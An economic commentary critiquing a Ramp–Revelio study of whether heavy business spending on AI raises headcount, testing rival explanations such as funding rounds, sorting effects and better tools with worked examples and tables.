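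But the gap in this example then stays at 7.4 percent, while the published gap nearly triples between month 6 and month 12. A single decision to expand, followed by ordinary recruiting, can explain the slow start but not the later growth, which requires firms to keep deciding to hire.

Even if the learning account is right, recruiting takes up part of the delay. If firms take two or three months to fill a position, they had decided by about month 3 or 4 to hire the extra people who joined by month 6. By then, employees would have had to find good uses for AI and spread them through the firm, and the firm would have had to see enough benefit to commit to new salaries. That is possible at a small company, but it is fast. An expansion planned before the AI purchase, for example with money from a funding round, fits this timing more easily.

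Job postings would help to distinguish a delay in hiring from a delay caused by learning to use AI. If firms decide to expand when they adopt AI, their postings should rise around the adoption month, and headcount should follow a few months later. If they have to learn first, postings should also stay flat for the first few months. Postings alone would not show why a firm decided to expand, but an immediate rise would be hard to reconcile with a long learning period.

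Separate figures for hires and departures would also help tell the explanations apart. Kharazian and colleagues note that Revelio's career histories can measure both, but they report only headcounts and workforce shares. A gap can open because a firm hires more people or because fewer people leave, and only extra hiring takes recruiting time. The study plots entry-level staff and managers separately, which could in principle show whether growth starts later in positions that take longer to fill. However, the charts are too coarse for that, and the text gives no monthly figures for either group.

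The steady widening of the gap is weak evidence of learning, because any lasting change in the hiring rate makes headcounts diverge over time. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, found a gap in Denmark that also started near zero and grew month by month, but in the opposite direction. Relative to firms without AI, firms that first used it in 2023 fell below their earlier growth path by about 6 percent after two years and 11 percent by late 2025, mainly because they hired fewer people. Firms learning to expand can't explain that decline, even though it was just as gradual.

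### AI spending that keeps rising

Heavy adopters' AI spending rose after the first three months, but Kharazian does not say by how much. The month-12 estimate may therefore describe firms that use far more AI than they did at month 3. If hiring responds quickly to the amount of AI a firm uses, the headcount gap would widen as spending rises, even if nobody needed time to learn to use AI.

This explanation predicts that growth follows increases in spending, whenever they happen. A firm that spends $100 per employee from the first month should grow early. A firm that spends $30 until month 8 and then moves to $100 should speed up after month 8. A firm that stays at $30 should not speed up. The learning account predicts that even a firm whose spending never changes will grow slowly at first and then faster.

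Kharazian and colleagues report that spending in the first three months correlated closely with spending two years later. That supports their use of early spending to sort firms into groups, but it doesn't mean spending stayed level. The correlation would be perfect even if every firm tripled its spending.

Ramp has the monthly payments, so the study could plot AI spending per employee next to the headcount path. The spending would have to be divided by current headcount, because new employees need AI subscriptions too. At the heavy adopters' early average of $33.67 per employee, a firm of 27 pays $909 a month. If it grows by 20.7 percent, the published gap at month 12, its bill rises to about $1,097 even if spending per employee stays the same.

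Dividing AI spending by headcount does not fully rule out growth as the cause of higher spending, since a growing firm may also have more money to buy better tools. If spending per employee rises before hiring does, more AI could be causing the growth, but if it rises afterward, growth is probably causing the spending.

Higher spending could also result from learning, because a firm that finds good uses for AI will want more of it. So a rise in spending before hiring would not rule out the study's explanation. A better check would be to look at firms whose spending per employee stayed about level. If they too grew after a delay, rising spending could not be the reason. Selecting firms by their spending after adoption could bias the result, since a firm's hiring plans can affect its AI budget, but the check would still be useful.

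### Better tools in 2024 and 2025

The AI tools on sale in 2023 were much weaker than those available two years later. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites figures showing that AI systems solved 4.4 percent of the problems on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. Kharazian and colleagues suspect that the job gains came from coding agents and API use rather than simple chat subscriptions. Some early adopters may have paid for AI for a year or more before they could buy a product that would change how fast they grew.

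Distinguishing learning from waiting for better tools requires comparing firms that adopted at different dates. The hypothetical example below compares a case where learning takes six months with one where no learning is needed but the tools become good enough only in October 2024.

| Adoption month | Growth starts if learning takes 6 months | Growth starts if good tools arrive in October 2024 | Delay when waiting for tools |
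|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | July 2023 | October 2024 | 21 months |
| July 2023 | January 2024 | October 2024 | 15 months |
| January 2024 | July 2024 | October 2024 | 9 months |
| July 2024 | January 2025 | October 2024 | 3 months |
| January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2025 | None |

If learning causes the delay, job growth starts about equally long after adoption in every cohort. If the delay comes from waiting for better tools, all the cohorts that adopted before those tools arrived start growing at the same calendar date, and firms that adopt later start growing immediately.

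The published path averages over cohorts, which can hide this difference. Suppose the five cohorts in the table are equally large, and each one's gap widens by 0.02 log points a month once growth starts. In the tools case, the average gap is 0.012 at month 3 and 0.036 at month 6. It widens by 0.004 a month until month 3 and by 0.008 a month over the next three months, so growth seems to speed up even though the example assumes no learning by firms. Cohorts dropping out can't explain the speed-up, because all five still have data at month 6.

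Kharazian and colleagues could check this without new data. They already have a separate estimate for every cohort and month, so they could show separate paths for firms that adopted in 2023, 2024 and 2025, or average the effects by calendar month, but the paper does neither. The separate paths would probably reveal more about the delay than any other missing result, because they would also show whether the changing mix of firms produces it.

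The results might be less clear than those in the table. Tools improved gradually, so growth may not have taken off on a single date. Later adopters might also learn faster by copying earlier ones, which would shorten the delay under the learning account too. According to the letter, firms that use AI well have no incentive to publish their methods, so there may not have been much copying. Even so, copying might cut the delay from six months to four, whereas if firms were waiting for better tools, the delay would shrink by a full month for each month later that a firm adopted.

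Ramp's vendor classification includes coding agents, so Ramp could also date each firm's first purchase of one. If job growth at firms already paying for AI followed that purchase rather than the month they first adopted AI, better tools would be the more convincing explanation.

The sector estimates are consistent with both improving AI tools and firms learning to use them. The only statistically significant gain is in the Information sector, which includes many software companies. Heavy adopters' staffing there was 13.4 percent above the comparison path. Better coding tools would help these firms most, but their technical staff would probably also learn to use AI faster.

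### Late updates to online profiles

Kharazian and colleagues ended their data in February 2026 because people are slow to update their profiles. If someone who joins a firm in March doesn't update their profile until July, the firm appears to have one fewer employee from March through June.

The effect of late profile updates depends on the start date people enter. Most people presumably enter the month they started the job, so their updates fill in the missing months and only the most recent headcounts remain too low. Ending the data a few months before publication is a sensible way to deal with this.

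Recent hires missing from the data would make the climb in employment look too shallow, so they wouldn't explain the delay. The estimate for 24 months after adoption uses only headcounts from late 2024 to November 2025, while the estimate for the adoption month uses headcounts going back to late 2022. Later estimates therefore depend more on recent headcounts, and unrecorded hires would lower them more.

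Some people may instead enter the month they updated their profile as their start date. Waiting longer to collect the data would not remove these errors, which would make hiring seem to start later than it did. But a large share of new employees would have to misdate their jobs by several months to make an immediate rise look like a delay of that length. Late profile updates could easily shift the apparent start of growth by some weeks, but they are unlikely to account for most of the delay.

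Payroll records, which date every wage payment, would settle whether late profile updates explain the delay. Bonin and colleagues had such records for Denmark, but checking the Ramp–Revelio result this way would require payroll data for the same US firms. Revelio could run an easier test by measuring the same months again. If its headcounts for autumn 2025 are noticeably higher when calculated from profiles collected a year later, late updates matter. Ramp may also have a rough check in its own records, since it charges some customers per user and so knows when they add people to its software.

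### Which explanations the study tested

Several of these causes could operate together, and recruiting time must delay any extra hiring to some extent. The study did little to separate them beyond setting a cut-off date for the profile data.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Did the study test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A similar delay in every cohort, and a longer one at older and larger firms | No |
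| Recruiting time | Job postings rise at adoption, and headcount follows a few months later | No |
| Rising AI spending | Growth follows increases in spending per employee, with no speeding up where spending stays level | No, although the authors checked that early and later spending correlate |
| Better tools | Early cohorts start growing at the same calendar date, and later ones grow at once | No |
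| Late profile updates | Payroll records show growth starting earlier than the profiles do | No, but the authors ended the data in February 2026 to limit the problem |

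## How spending intensity was measured and what it may stand for

The study's other main pattern is that job growth is linked to AI spending, which Kharazian and colleagues explain by a minimum level of spending. That explanation depends on what spending per employee measures, which is in large part firm size.

### The formula

Kharazian and colleagues ranked adopting firms by

spending per employee = (AI spending in months 0, 1 and 2) / (3 × headcount in month −1)

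where month 0 is the adoption month. Suppose a firm has 27 employees in April, adopts AI in May, and pays AI vendors $700 in May, $900 in June and $1,100 in July. Its spending per employee is 2,700 / (3 × 27), or $33.33 a month. If it hires three people in June, the figure stays the same, because the formula uses April's headcount. It also stays the same if the firm triples its AI budget in August or cancels everything.

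The authors also tried total AI spending, AI's share of all spending, and the number of AI vendors. They give three reasons for preferring spending per employee:

- It correlated closely with the use of more complex products, such as coding agents and APIs.
- It uses only the first three months, so it doesn't depend on what happened to the firm later.
- Dividing by headcount before adoption makes firms of different sizes comparable, and later hiring cannot change the result.

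The last two are good reasons. A measure based on two years of spending would put some firms in the top group because they had grown. The first reason matters most for interpreting the result, but the paper gives no figure for the correlation. It also gives no headcount estimates for the rejected measures. If firms with the most AI vendors, or the largest AI share of their budgets, had also grown faster, the link to spending would be much more convincing.

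### Heavy adopters are much smaller firms

| | Heavy adopters | Light adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,664 | 3,969 |
| Average headcount before adoption | 26.7 | 193.4 |
| Average monthly AI spending per employee | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Average salary | $125,683 | $103,916 |
| Share in information, finance or professional services | 63.8% | 50.2% |
| Median headcount growth in the year before adoption | 8.9% | 5.4% |

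Multiplying average headcount by average spending per employee gives a monthly AI bill of very roughly $900 for a heavy adopter and $540 for a light one. Heavy adopters spend 12 times as much per employee, but their total bill is only 1.7 times as large because light adopters have 7 times as many employees. On a logarithmic scale, the difference in headcount accounts for about four fifths of the gap in spending per employee.

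This estimate is crude because multiplying two averages does not give the average bill. If one firm has 5 employees and spends $60 on each, and another has 95 employees and spends $10 on each, their bills are $300 and $950, which average $625. But multiplying their average headcount of 50 by their average spending per employee of $35 gives $1,750. Smaller firms tend to spend more per employee, so both $900 and $540 are probably too high, and not necessarily by the same proportion. Ramp could resolve the uncertainty by publishing the average bills.

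The same relationship holds across Ramp's customers. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), median AI spending per employee in July 2026 was $22.79 a month at firms with fewer than 25 employees, $9.28 at firms with 25 to 99, and $3.39 at larger ones. Spending varied even more by funding, with a median of $76.29 at firms backed by venture capital and $7.38 at firms owned by private equity.

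Ranking firms by AI spending per employee puts small, venture-backed firms near the top, even when their total spending is ordinary. Kharazian's argument about fixed costs would explain why small firms spend more per employee. If that argument is right, heavy and light spenders differ both in how much AI they buy and in what it can do for them.

### There is no $30 cutoff

Some coverage mistakes the average of about $30 per employee for the threshold between the groups. *Heavy AI Adopters Grew Headcount 10%. The Rest Saw Nothing* (Ellison, 2026) defines heavy adopters as firms spending "roughly $30 or more" per employee per month. Dunham makes the same mistake, calling the threshold "lower than it might sound" and then giving the $30 average. Big Technology correctly reports $33.67 as an average.

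The cutoff is the spending per employee that separates the top third of adopters from the rest, and Kharazian and colleagues do not publish it. It must be below the heavy adopters' average, and is probably far below it, because a few big spenders pull an average up. For example, five firms that spend $9, $12, $18, $30 and $100 per employee average almost $34, though four of them spend $30 or less. If spending per employee is roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the two group averages imply a cutoff of about $8. The true figure could easily be several dollars higher or lower.

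With a cutoff that low, some small firms would count as heavy adopters as soon as they met the adoption rule. The rule requires spending at least $100 a month, which is $8.33 per employee at a firm of 12 but only 50 cents per employee at a firm of 200.

Two articles also get the size of the heavy adopters wrong. Ellison calls them "typically larger" than their peers, and SmarterX's *True or False* describes them as "already larger". Heavy adopters average 27 employees, compared with 104 for never-adopters. The paper's statement that adopters are larger than other firms applies only to all adopters taken together, who average 144.

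The labels "heavy" and "light" also depend on when firms adopted AI, which for most of these firms was between 2023 and 2025. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, put the median firm's AI spending in October 2026 at $16.32 per employee a month. Firms in the top 10 percent spent $801 and those in the top 1 percent $10,200. A heavy adopter in the study, at $33.67 in its first three months, was much closer to the median firm of late 2026 than to firms in the top 10 percent. The study therefore provides little evidence about firms that spend hundreds of dollars per employee.

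The light adopters in the Ramp–Revelio study don't include the lightest users of AI. The study would class a firm that never spent more than $50 in a month as a never-adopter, and Chase (2026) found that most small businesses paying for AI on its business cards spent no more than that in July.

### Results by role

The growth at heavy adopters was spread across most kinds of work. The table shows the average effects over months 0 to 24, converted to percentages.

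| Headcount in | Heavy adopters | Light adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level jobs | +12.0% | −1.7% |
| All other jobs | +7.7% | +0.4% |
| Sales | +10.3% | −0.5% |
| Administration | +7.8% | −0.1% |
| Engineering | +7.3% | −0.4% |
| Customer service | +6.3% | −2.0% |
| Marketing | +5.7% | +1.4% |
| Science | +5.6% | +3.2% |
| Finance | +4.6% | −1.2% |
| Operations | +2.2% | 0.0% |

None of the light adopters' estimates in the table is significant at the 5 percent level. All the heavy adopters' estimates are, except those for marketing, finance and operations.

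Oddly, heavy adopters' total headcount rose by 10.2 percent while almost every function rose by less. Much of the gap probably comes from how the study handled zeros. Many small firms have nobody in a given function, and zero has no logarithm, so Kharazian and colleagues added one to each count before taking logs. This shrinks the estimates for small teams. If a ten-person team grows by 10 percent, its adjusted count rises from 11 to 12, or 9.1 percent. For a two-person team, the adjusted count rises from 3 to 3.2, or 6.7 percent. Heavy adopters average 27 employees, so most of their teams must be tiny. The differences between functions are also small compared with their standard errors, which are mostly 2 to 3 percentage points, so the figures are compatible with every function having grown at about the same rate.

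That makes them a poor guide to what AI did inside these firms. If coding agents drove the growth, engineering might have been expected to stand out, but it didn't. The Ramp–Revelio study suggests that cheaper software production makes it worthwhile to expand the whole company. But a company would also expand as a whole after raising money or winning a large customer.

Entry-level jobs are the only group that seems to have grown faster than the rest. Their share of the workforce rose by 1.15 percentage points at heavy adopters, relative to the comparison firms, and fell by 0.52 points at light adopters. At a firm of 27, the rise is about a third of a person. Kharazian believes that heavy adopters want people who already use AI well, and that recent graduates are a natural source of them. The study has no data on applicants' AI skills. A startup that began with a few experienced people might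 hire more juniors as it grew, regardless of what software it bought.

### Results by sector

Kharazian and colleagues also estimated the average effect for each of six sector groups. The figures below are in log points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Sector group | Heavy adopters | Light adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.126 (0.058) | −0.028 (0.044) |
| Professional and technical services | 0.069 (0.049) | −0.036 (0.028) |
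| Health, education and public services | 0.052 (0.144) | −0.055 (0.042) |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.005 (0.044) | 0.008 (0.024) |
| Consumer, administrative, real estate and other services | −0.012 (0.041) | 0.015 (0.029) |
| Finance and insurance | −0.030 (0.080) | 0.058 (0.078) |

The one significant estimate, for heavy adopters in Information, has a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from about 1 to 27 percent. The Ramp–Revelio study describes the gains as concentrated in that sector. The point estimates fit that description, but the other sectors' estimates are too imprecise to show that they gained less. Even the gap between Information and consumer services, 0.138 log points with a standard error of about 0.071, is just short of significant.

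In the table, heavy adopters in Information did better than light adopters by 0.154 log points, which is just statistically significant. The difference has the same sign in professional services and health. In the other three groups, heavy adopters did slightly worse, although random error could easily account for that. The finding that heavy spenders grow faster therefore comes mainly from software-related and professional firms, and is of limited use to a construction company or an insurer.

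### Is there a minimum level of spending?

In the letter announcing the study, Kharazian wrote that AI adoption is "subject to a minimum threshold". The paper concludes, only a little more cautiously, that the estimates "point to a threshold". In both, the threshold concerns the kind of AI as well as the amount. Heavy adopters supposedly buy coding agents, API access and models from several vendors, which change how a company works, unlike the simple chat subscriptions that light adopters buy. Kharazian told Dunham that many firms have only "a chatbot subscription here and there".

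Two groups are too few to show a threshold, a level of spending above which firms grow noticeably faster than firms just below it. The study has one average for the bottom two thirds of adopters and one for the top third, and many different curves relating spending to growth would fit both closely.

The estimates are consistent with a straight line with no threshold, in which each dollar of monthly spending per employee raises headcount by the same small amount. The heavy adopters' estimate of 0.097 log points at $33.67 equals about 0.0029 per dollar. At that rate, light adopters, who spend $2.78, would see a gain of 0.008, or 0.8 percent. Their actual estimate is −0.006 with a standard error of 0.016, so the predicted gain is within one standard error of it.

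Light adopters may have gained nothing from AI, or they may have gained as many jobs per dollar as heavy adopters did. A gain of 10.2 percent at a heavy adopter with 27 employees is 2.7 extra people, for about $900 of AI spending. At the same rate per dollar, a light adopter's $540 would bring 1.6 extra people. In a firm of 193, that is a rise of 0.8 percent, which the study could not detect.

The estimates are evidence against some other relationships between spending and job growth. If the first few dollars had produced most of the growth, light adopters should have gained several percent, but the upper end of their range is 2.6 percent. Kharazian and colleagues could look for a threshold by splitting the 5,633 adopters into ten spending groups of about 560. Even separate estimates for the bottom and middle thirds, which they merged, would help.

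A finer split would still leave the problem that firms chose how much to spend. Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, worked out what such comparisons can show. They write ATT(a | b) for the average effect that dose a would have on units that in fact received dose b. With heavy and light spending as the doses, the gap between the study's two estimates splits into two parts:

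ATT(heavy | heavy) − ATT(light | light) = [ATT(heavy | heavy) − ATT(light | heavy)] + [ATT(light | heavy) − ATT(light | light)]

The part in the first brackets is what heavy adopters gained by spending heavily instead of lightly. A business owner deciding whether to raise an AI budget needs a number like this. The rest, which Callaway and colleagues call selection bias, is the difference between what light spending would have done for heavy adopters and what it did for light adopters.

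In the Ramp–Revelio study, the difference in job growth between heavy and light adopters is 0.103. Suppose that the heavy adopters, which are mostly small technology firms, would have gained 0.080 from light spending alone. Then their extra spending added only 0.017, and the other 0.086 reflects differences between the two groups of firms. In that case, a light adopter that raised its budget to $33 per employee in the hope of growing by 10 percent would fall short.

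The parallel-trends assumption concerns only how firms would have grown without AI, so it allows high- and low-spending firms to respond differently to the same amount of spending. Comparing spending levels requires the stronger assumption that they would respond alike. Data from the months before adoption cannot test this, because no firm had yet spent anything on AI. Callaway and colleagues therefore regard the stronger assumption as much more demanding than the usual one.

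Kharazian and colleagues write that the pattern across the two groups strengthens their interpretation. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made a similar argument in 1965, when he wrote that smoking was more credible as a cause of lung cancer because the death rate rose steadily with the number of cigarettes smoked. But his evidence covered many levels of smoking. The pattern here adds much less support because it covers only two levels of spending, and the firms have 27 employees in one group and 193 in the other.

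### What the money bought

The paper does not estimate the effects of different AI products separately, so the claim that coding agents and APIs succeed where chat subscriptions fail rests on the unpublished correlation between spending per employee and product type. Ramp reports that its AI Index now separates subscriptions, coding agents and API tokens, so it could test the claim directly by comparing firms of similar size and spending per employee that bought different products.

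Heavy adopters may include many firms that bought only chat subscriptions. At $20 a seat, their $33.67 per employee would more than cover a subscription for everyone, while the light adopters' $2.78 would cover about one employee in seven. The main difference between the groups could then be how many people had access to AI, not how advanced the tools were. If so, chat subscriptions might be enough for job growth, provided the whole staff had them.

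The heavy adopters' early spending also looks small for intensive use of coding agents. These firms averaged 7.7 engineers, so even if all of the roughly $900 a month went towards engineers' use of AI, it would come to about $117 each. The median in Stanford Computer Science's *AI Spend Index*, which collects figures from 352 companies, is $356 per developer per month. The companies in the index are much larger and chose to contribute their data, and developers used coding agents less when most of the study's firms adopted AI. Still, the comparison casts doubt on whether the typical heavy adopter was transforming its engineering in its first three months.

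Total AI spending by department is a poor guide to what a firm with 27 employees bought in 2024. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026, which seems to support the paper's interpretation. But according to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive, so total spending mostly reflects a few very large buyers.

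Steele and Cruz (2026) argue in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* that such large headcount growth alongside so little AI spending raises questions about whether AI caused it. The month-12 estimate raises the same doubt, because the extra salaries would far exceed the AI bill.

Even a free tool could change a company, for example by lowering its fixed costs, so a low price does not prove a small effect. But such changes would have to happen often enough to raise the average across 1,664 firms. Steele and Cruz's objection is a good reason for doubt, because firms that are about to expand can easily afford $900 a month, but it is no more than that, since they do not offer a rival estimate.

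*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, with Stevens, 1 December 2026) provides more recent evidence on how businesses use AI. If AI agents worked around the clock, each day would have about a seventh (14.3 percent) of the week's token use. Sunday's share was 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and fell to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as its share of card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

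That would help explain how AI spending and headcount could rise together, since a tool that needs a person to operate it does not replace everyone who might use it. But the inference is uncertain. One reader pointed out that a fully automatic support agent would also be busiest on weekdays, when customers send most of their requests. The figures also mostly cover the period after the study's employment data end, and the biggest token users probably dominate them.

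### Fast-growing firms can change groups

A further problem with the formula is that each firm's label depends on its headcount just before it adopts AI, so a firm that grows while it waits can end up in a different group. Kharazian and colleagues do not discuss this problem. It is an inference from their method, and nobody has shown how large it is.

Suppose two firms each have 27 employees today and will each spend $900 a month once they adopt AI. One adopts now, spending about $33 per employee each month. The other adopts two years from now, after growing to 90 employees, and spends $10 per employee each month. If the cutoff is $12, the first firm is classed as a heavy adopter and the second as a light one.

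The late firm would have been a good comparison for the early firm, because the two were the same size at the same time and would go on to spend the same amount on AI. But the study compares heavy adopters only with future heavy adopters, which excludes the late firm. The later adopters that remain in the comparison are disproportionately firms that grew little.

This can produce a large estimate even if AI has no effect on employment. Suppose that out of every 100 such firms, 20 grow from 27 to 90 employees over two years and 80 grow by 10 percent, with or without AI. The heavy adopters then grow by 0.317 log points on average. Among the later adopters, the 20 fast growers are now classed as light, so the comparison group is the other 80, which grow by 0.095 log points. The sorting alone therefore produces an estimated AI effect of 0.222 log points, or 25 percent.

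The distortion increases with time. After one year, the fast growers would have about 49 employees, and those adopting then would spend $18 per employee and still count as heavy spenders. Estimates for later months rely on comparison firms that waited longer to adopt, so more of the fast growers among them have crossed the cutoff for heavy spending. The gap would therefore start near zero and keep widening, much like the published path.

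Shrinking firms move the other way, from light to heavy. A firm with 200 employees and a $900 bill would be light, at $4.50 per employee. If it cuts its staff to 60 before adopting, the same bill comes to $15 per employee, and the firm's decline is included in the data for the heavy comparison group.

Light adopters would look worse for the same reason, since their comparison group gains the fast growers and loses some of the shrinking firms. Their published average of −0.006 shows no large distortion. But the average may not fully reflect the distortion, because it is spread across more than twice as many light adopters, early months get most of the weight, and a small real gain from AI could be offsetting it.

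Estimates near zero before adoption would not rule out the problem. Growth before the early firm's adoption date lowers spending per employee for both firms, so the sorting affects both similarly in those months. After that date, growth can still change the late firm's label but not the early firm's.

Official job statistics have a well-known problem of the same type. Butani, Clayton and colleagues (2006), in *Business employment dynamics*, show that job growth by firm size in the US depends on when size is measured. If firms are classified by headcount at the start of each quarter, those with one to four employees gain more than 900,000 jobs. If they are classified by headcount at the end, the same size class loses almost 200,000. A firm that grows from 3 employees to 13 belongs to that class under the first rule but not the second.

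The sorting problem would disappear if AI bills rose in proportion to headcount. If the late firm paid $33 for each of its 90 employees, its bill would be about $3,000 and it would still be a heavy adopter. Per-seat subscriptions work this way, and AI use that employees start themselves should too. Larger firms on Ramp spend much less per employee, but that is a comparison between different firms, and a startup may keep spending the same amount per employee as it grows. AI budgets have also risen over the years, which would help keep late adopters in the heavy group.

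The size of the problem also depends on the cutoff. At $8, the late firm would stay heavy until it passed 112 employees. Few firms quadruple in two years, and the median heavy adopter had been growing by only 8.9 percent a year. The problem would then come mostly from a few very fast growers and from firms already close to the cutoff. Depending on how many such firms there are, it could be negligible or account for a good part of the estimate.

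Ramp and Revelio could test how much sorting contributes to the heavy adopters' estimate by measuring every firm's headcount in the same month. To compare later adopters with firms that adopted in March 2024, they would divide each later adopter's eventual AI bill by its February 2024 headcount, then sort the firms again. Both firms in the example would then have a figure of $33 per employee. If the heavy adopters' estimate stayed close to 0.097 log points, sorting would not explain much of it.

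A quicker check would be to rank firms by their total AI bill, a measure Kharazian and colleagues already tried. In the example both bills are $900, so the two firms would rank the same whatever their growth before adoption. If bills rise with staff, this ranking has the opposite fault, because fast-growing firms would move into the heavy group. If heavy adopters grew faster under both rankings, it would be hard to attribute the difference to sorting.

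## Checking whether heavy adopters would have grown anyway

Firms that bought AI were already growing much faster than firms that didn't. The median adopter's headcount grew by 6.0 percent in the year before adoption, according to Kharazian and colleagues, while the median never-adopter's grew by 1.6 percent in the year to December 2024. Venture capital had backed 34.0 percent of adopters but only 9.5 percent of never-adopters. Adopters also paid about $16,500 more per employee and had a larger share of engineers.

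The paper does not separately report what share of heavy adopters are venture-backed, but the share is probably well above 34 percent. Kharazian wrote in the letter that a company's AI adoption is easier to predict from its investors than from its sector, and that venture-backed firms use AI more intensely. The firms with the largest estimated gains were therefore also the most likely to have investors paying for growth.

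Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how much this kind of selection can matter. They studied 5,414 companies, many of which bought the coding assistant GitHub Copilot after January 2023, and also took their headcounts from Revelio Labs. In a simple comparison around the adoption date, adopters' technical headcount was 1.8 percent higher. But adopters' technical headcount had already been rising relative to that of other firms before they bought Copilot, and it rose more slowly afterwards.

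Raymond and Dillon then used the dates of contract reviews, which GitHub and its customers had scheduled before Copilot went on sale and which had little to do with how fast a firm was growing. A review made it easier to buy Copilot, so a year later reviewed firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have it than firms still waiting for theirs. In this comparison, monthly technical hiring was 7.6 percent lower a year after the review. Technical headcount showed no detectable change, so the apparent gain disappeared once the comparison no longer depended on when firms chose to adopt.

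That doesn't show the Ramp–Revelio result is wrong. The average company in the Copilot study had 8,284 employees and was 47 years old, and the simple comparison that gave a misleading result did not use the Callaway–Sant'Anna method. Ramp also can't easily copy the contract-review approach, because a firm of 27 people can buy AI with a company card on any day.

### What the later adopters control for

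The comparison with not-yet adopters should remove much of the difference in growth between adopters and other firms. Kharazian told Dunham that even among firms growing at similar rates, "their growth accelerates following AI adoption". This is a good answer to the simplest objection, that fast-growing firms buy AI and keep growing fast, because a firm that grows by 9 percent every year doesn't speed up when it adopts. It doesn't rule out the possibility that firms buy AI because they are about to expand, since their growth would also speed up after adoption.

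The evidence that the groups were growing at similar rates is also weaker for heavy adopters. The paper's chart shows similar headcount trends for adopters and not-yet adopters before adoption, but it combines heavy and light adopters and plots average headcount, so large firms dominate it. Based on the number of firms and their average size, heavy adopters have about 44,000 employees and light adopters about 768,000. Heavy adopters make up roughly 5 percent of what the chart shows, so their trend could differ a lot from their comparison firms' without visibly moving the line.

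The separate check for each group flagged three of the 11 pre-period months for heavy adopters and none for light adopters. If heavy adopters and their comparison firms had been on the same path, each month would have had a 5 percent chance of a false flag, for an expected total of about half a flag. Three or more would occur about 1.5 percent of the time if the months were independent. The actual chance is higher because headcounts change slowly and every gap uses the same base month, so false flags tend to cluster. Three flags are still a warning that heavy adopters may already have been on a different path from their comparison firms.

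The flags mean different things depending on their direction, but the paper's text reports only how many there are. The chart of monthly estimates sets the gap to zero in the month before adoption, so a point below zero at month −12 means that heavy adopters grew faster than their comparison firms over the next 11 months, before they bought any AI. If they simply kept doing so, the published effect is too large. A point above zero means they had been growing more slowly. The later growth would then look more like a real change, but it could also be a rebound, for instance at a startup that stopped hiring when it was short of money and resumed after raising some.

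A steady existing trend could explain the whole month-12 estimate of 0.188 log points only if heavy adopters had outgrown their comparison firms by about 0.0145 log points a month before adoption. The gap between them at month −12 would then be about −0.16, or a tenth of the chart's height. If that gap was only −0.03, a steady trend would explain 0.035 of the month-12 estimate, just under a fifth. A steady trend is therefore a partial explanation at most, unless the flagged gaps are large. Publishing the 11 pre-adoption values would show whether they are.

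In the Information sector, the estimate for heavy adopters is 0.126 and none of the monthly gaps before adoption are flagged, which makes it better evidence than the overall result. But its standard error is more than twice as large, and the monthly gaps are presumably less precise too, so a gap of a size that was flagged in the full sample could go unflagged there.

### How the result changes with the comparison group

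Kharazian and colleagues also ran the analysis against never-adopters. The table compares the average effects in log points.

| Comparison group | Heavy adopters | Light adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-adopters | 0.118 (8 of 11 flags) | 0.063 (11 of 11 flags) | 0.055 |
| Not-yet adopters | 0.097 (3 of 11 flags) | −0.006 (no flags) | 0.103 |

Compared with never-adopters, light adopters also grew, by a statistically significant 6.5 percent. So only one of the two comparisons supports the claim that growth is associated only with heavy spending. Heavy adopters grew more than light adopters in both, but the gap is almost twice as large in the comparison the authors prefer.

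They have good reason to prefer it. All 11 months were flagged, so the light adopters were clearly on a different path from never-adopters before they bought AI. The median light adopter had been growing by 5.4 percent a year, compared with 1.6 percent for the median never-adopter, so a good part of the 6.5 percent would probably have come without AI.

The heavy adopters' estimate falls by only 0.021, while the light adopters' falls by 0.069. This is odd because heavy adopters had been growing at 8.9 percent a year, outgrowing never-adopters by even more than light adopters had. A better-matched comparison group should therefore lower their estimate more. Taken at face value, the small drop implies that future heavy adopters were growing only slightly faster than never-adopters, even though the median heavy adopter grew quickly in its last year before adoption.

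One possible reason is that heavy adopters tend to buy AI during a growth spurt. Another is the sorting problem, in which firms that grow quickly while they wait end up labelled as light adopters. Either would inflate the estimate for heavy adopters. The difference may also be partly noise, since the two heavy estimates have standard errors of 0.015 and 0.022. The two versions also weight months and cohorts slightly differently.

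The evidence is stronger for entry-level jobs. Heavy adopters' entry-level headcount rose by 0.113 log points relative to not-yet adopters, with two flags, and by 0.109 relative to never-adopters, with none. This is one of the paper's most solid results, because two very different comparison groups give almost the same estimate. But it doesn't show that AI caused the growth, since something else may have changed at the time of adoption.

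### The funding explanation

For a startup, the most obvious thing that could change at that time is its bank balance. A startup that raises money in January can buy AI subscriptions for everyone the same day, but it needs most of the year to hire the people the money was meant for. Even if the AI made no difference, payment records and headcounts would show an AI purchase, then a few months of little growth, then steady growth.

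Fundraising could also explain the link between AI spending and job growth. A firm that has just raised money has a large budget but has not yet used it to hire, so its spending per employee is high during the three months that determine whether it is labeled a heavy adopter. A firm with no new money buys a few AI subscriptions and stays about the same size. If future heavy adopters also wait for a funding round before buying AI, the comparison firms haven't raised their money yet.

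In a hypothetical example where AI has no effect on growth, 60 of every 100 heavy adopters buy AI in the month they raise money and then grow by 40 percent over a year. The other 40, and all the comparison firms, grow by 8 percent. The gap after a year is 0.6 × (ln 1.40 − ln 1.08) = 0.156 log points, or 17 percent, close to the published 20.7 percent. If only 20 of every 100 adopters had just raised money, the gap would be about 5 percent. Funding can explain most of the result only if it very often triggered heavy AI spending.

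Kharazian and colleagues adjust only for sector in their preferred specification, so they treat a software startup that has just raised $15 million as comparable to one that is running out of cash. They left out other controls because these barely improved the fit before adoption, but a funding round that closes in the same month a firm adopts AI would not show up in that fit.

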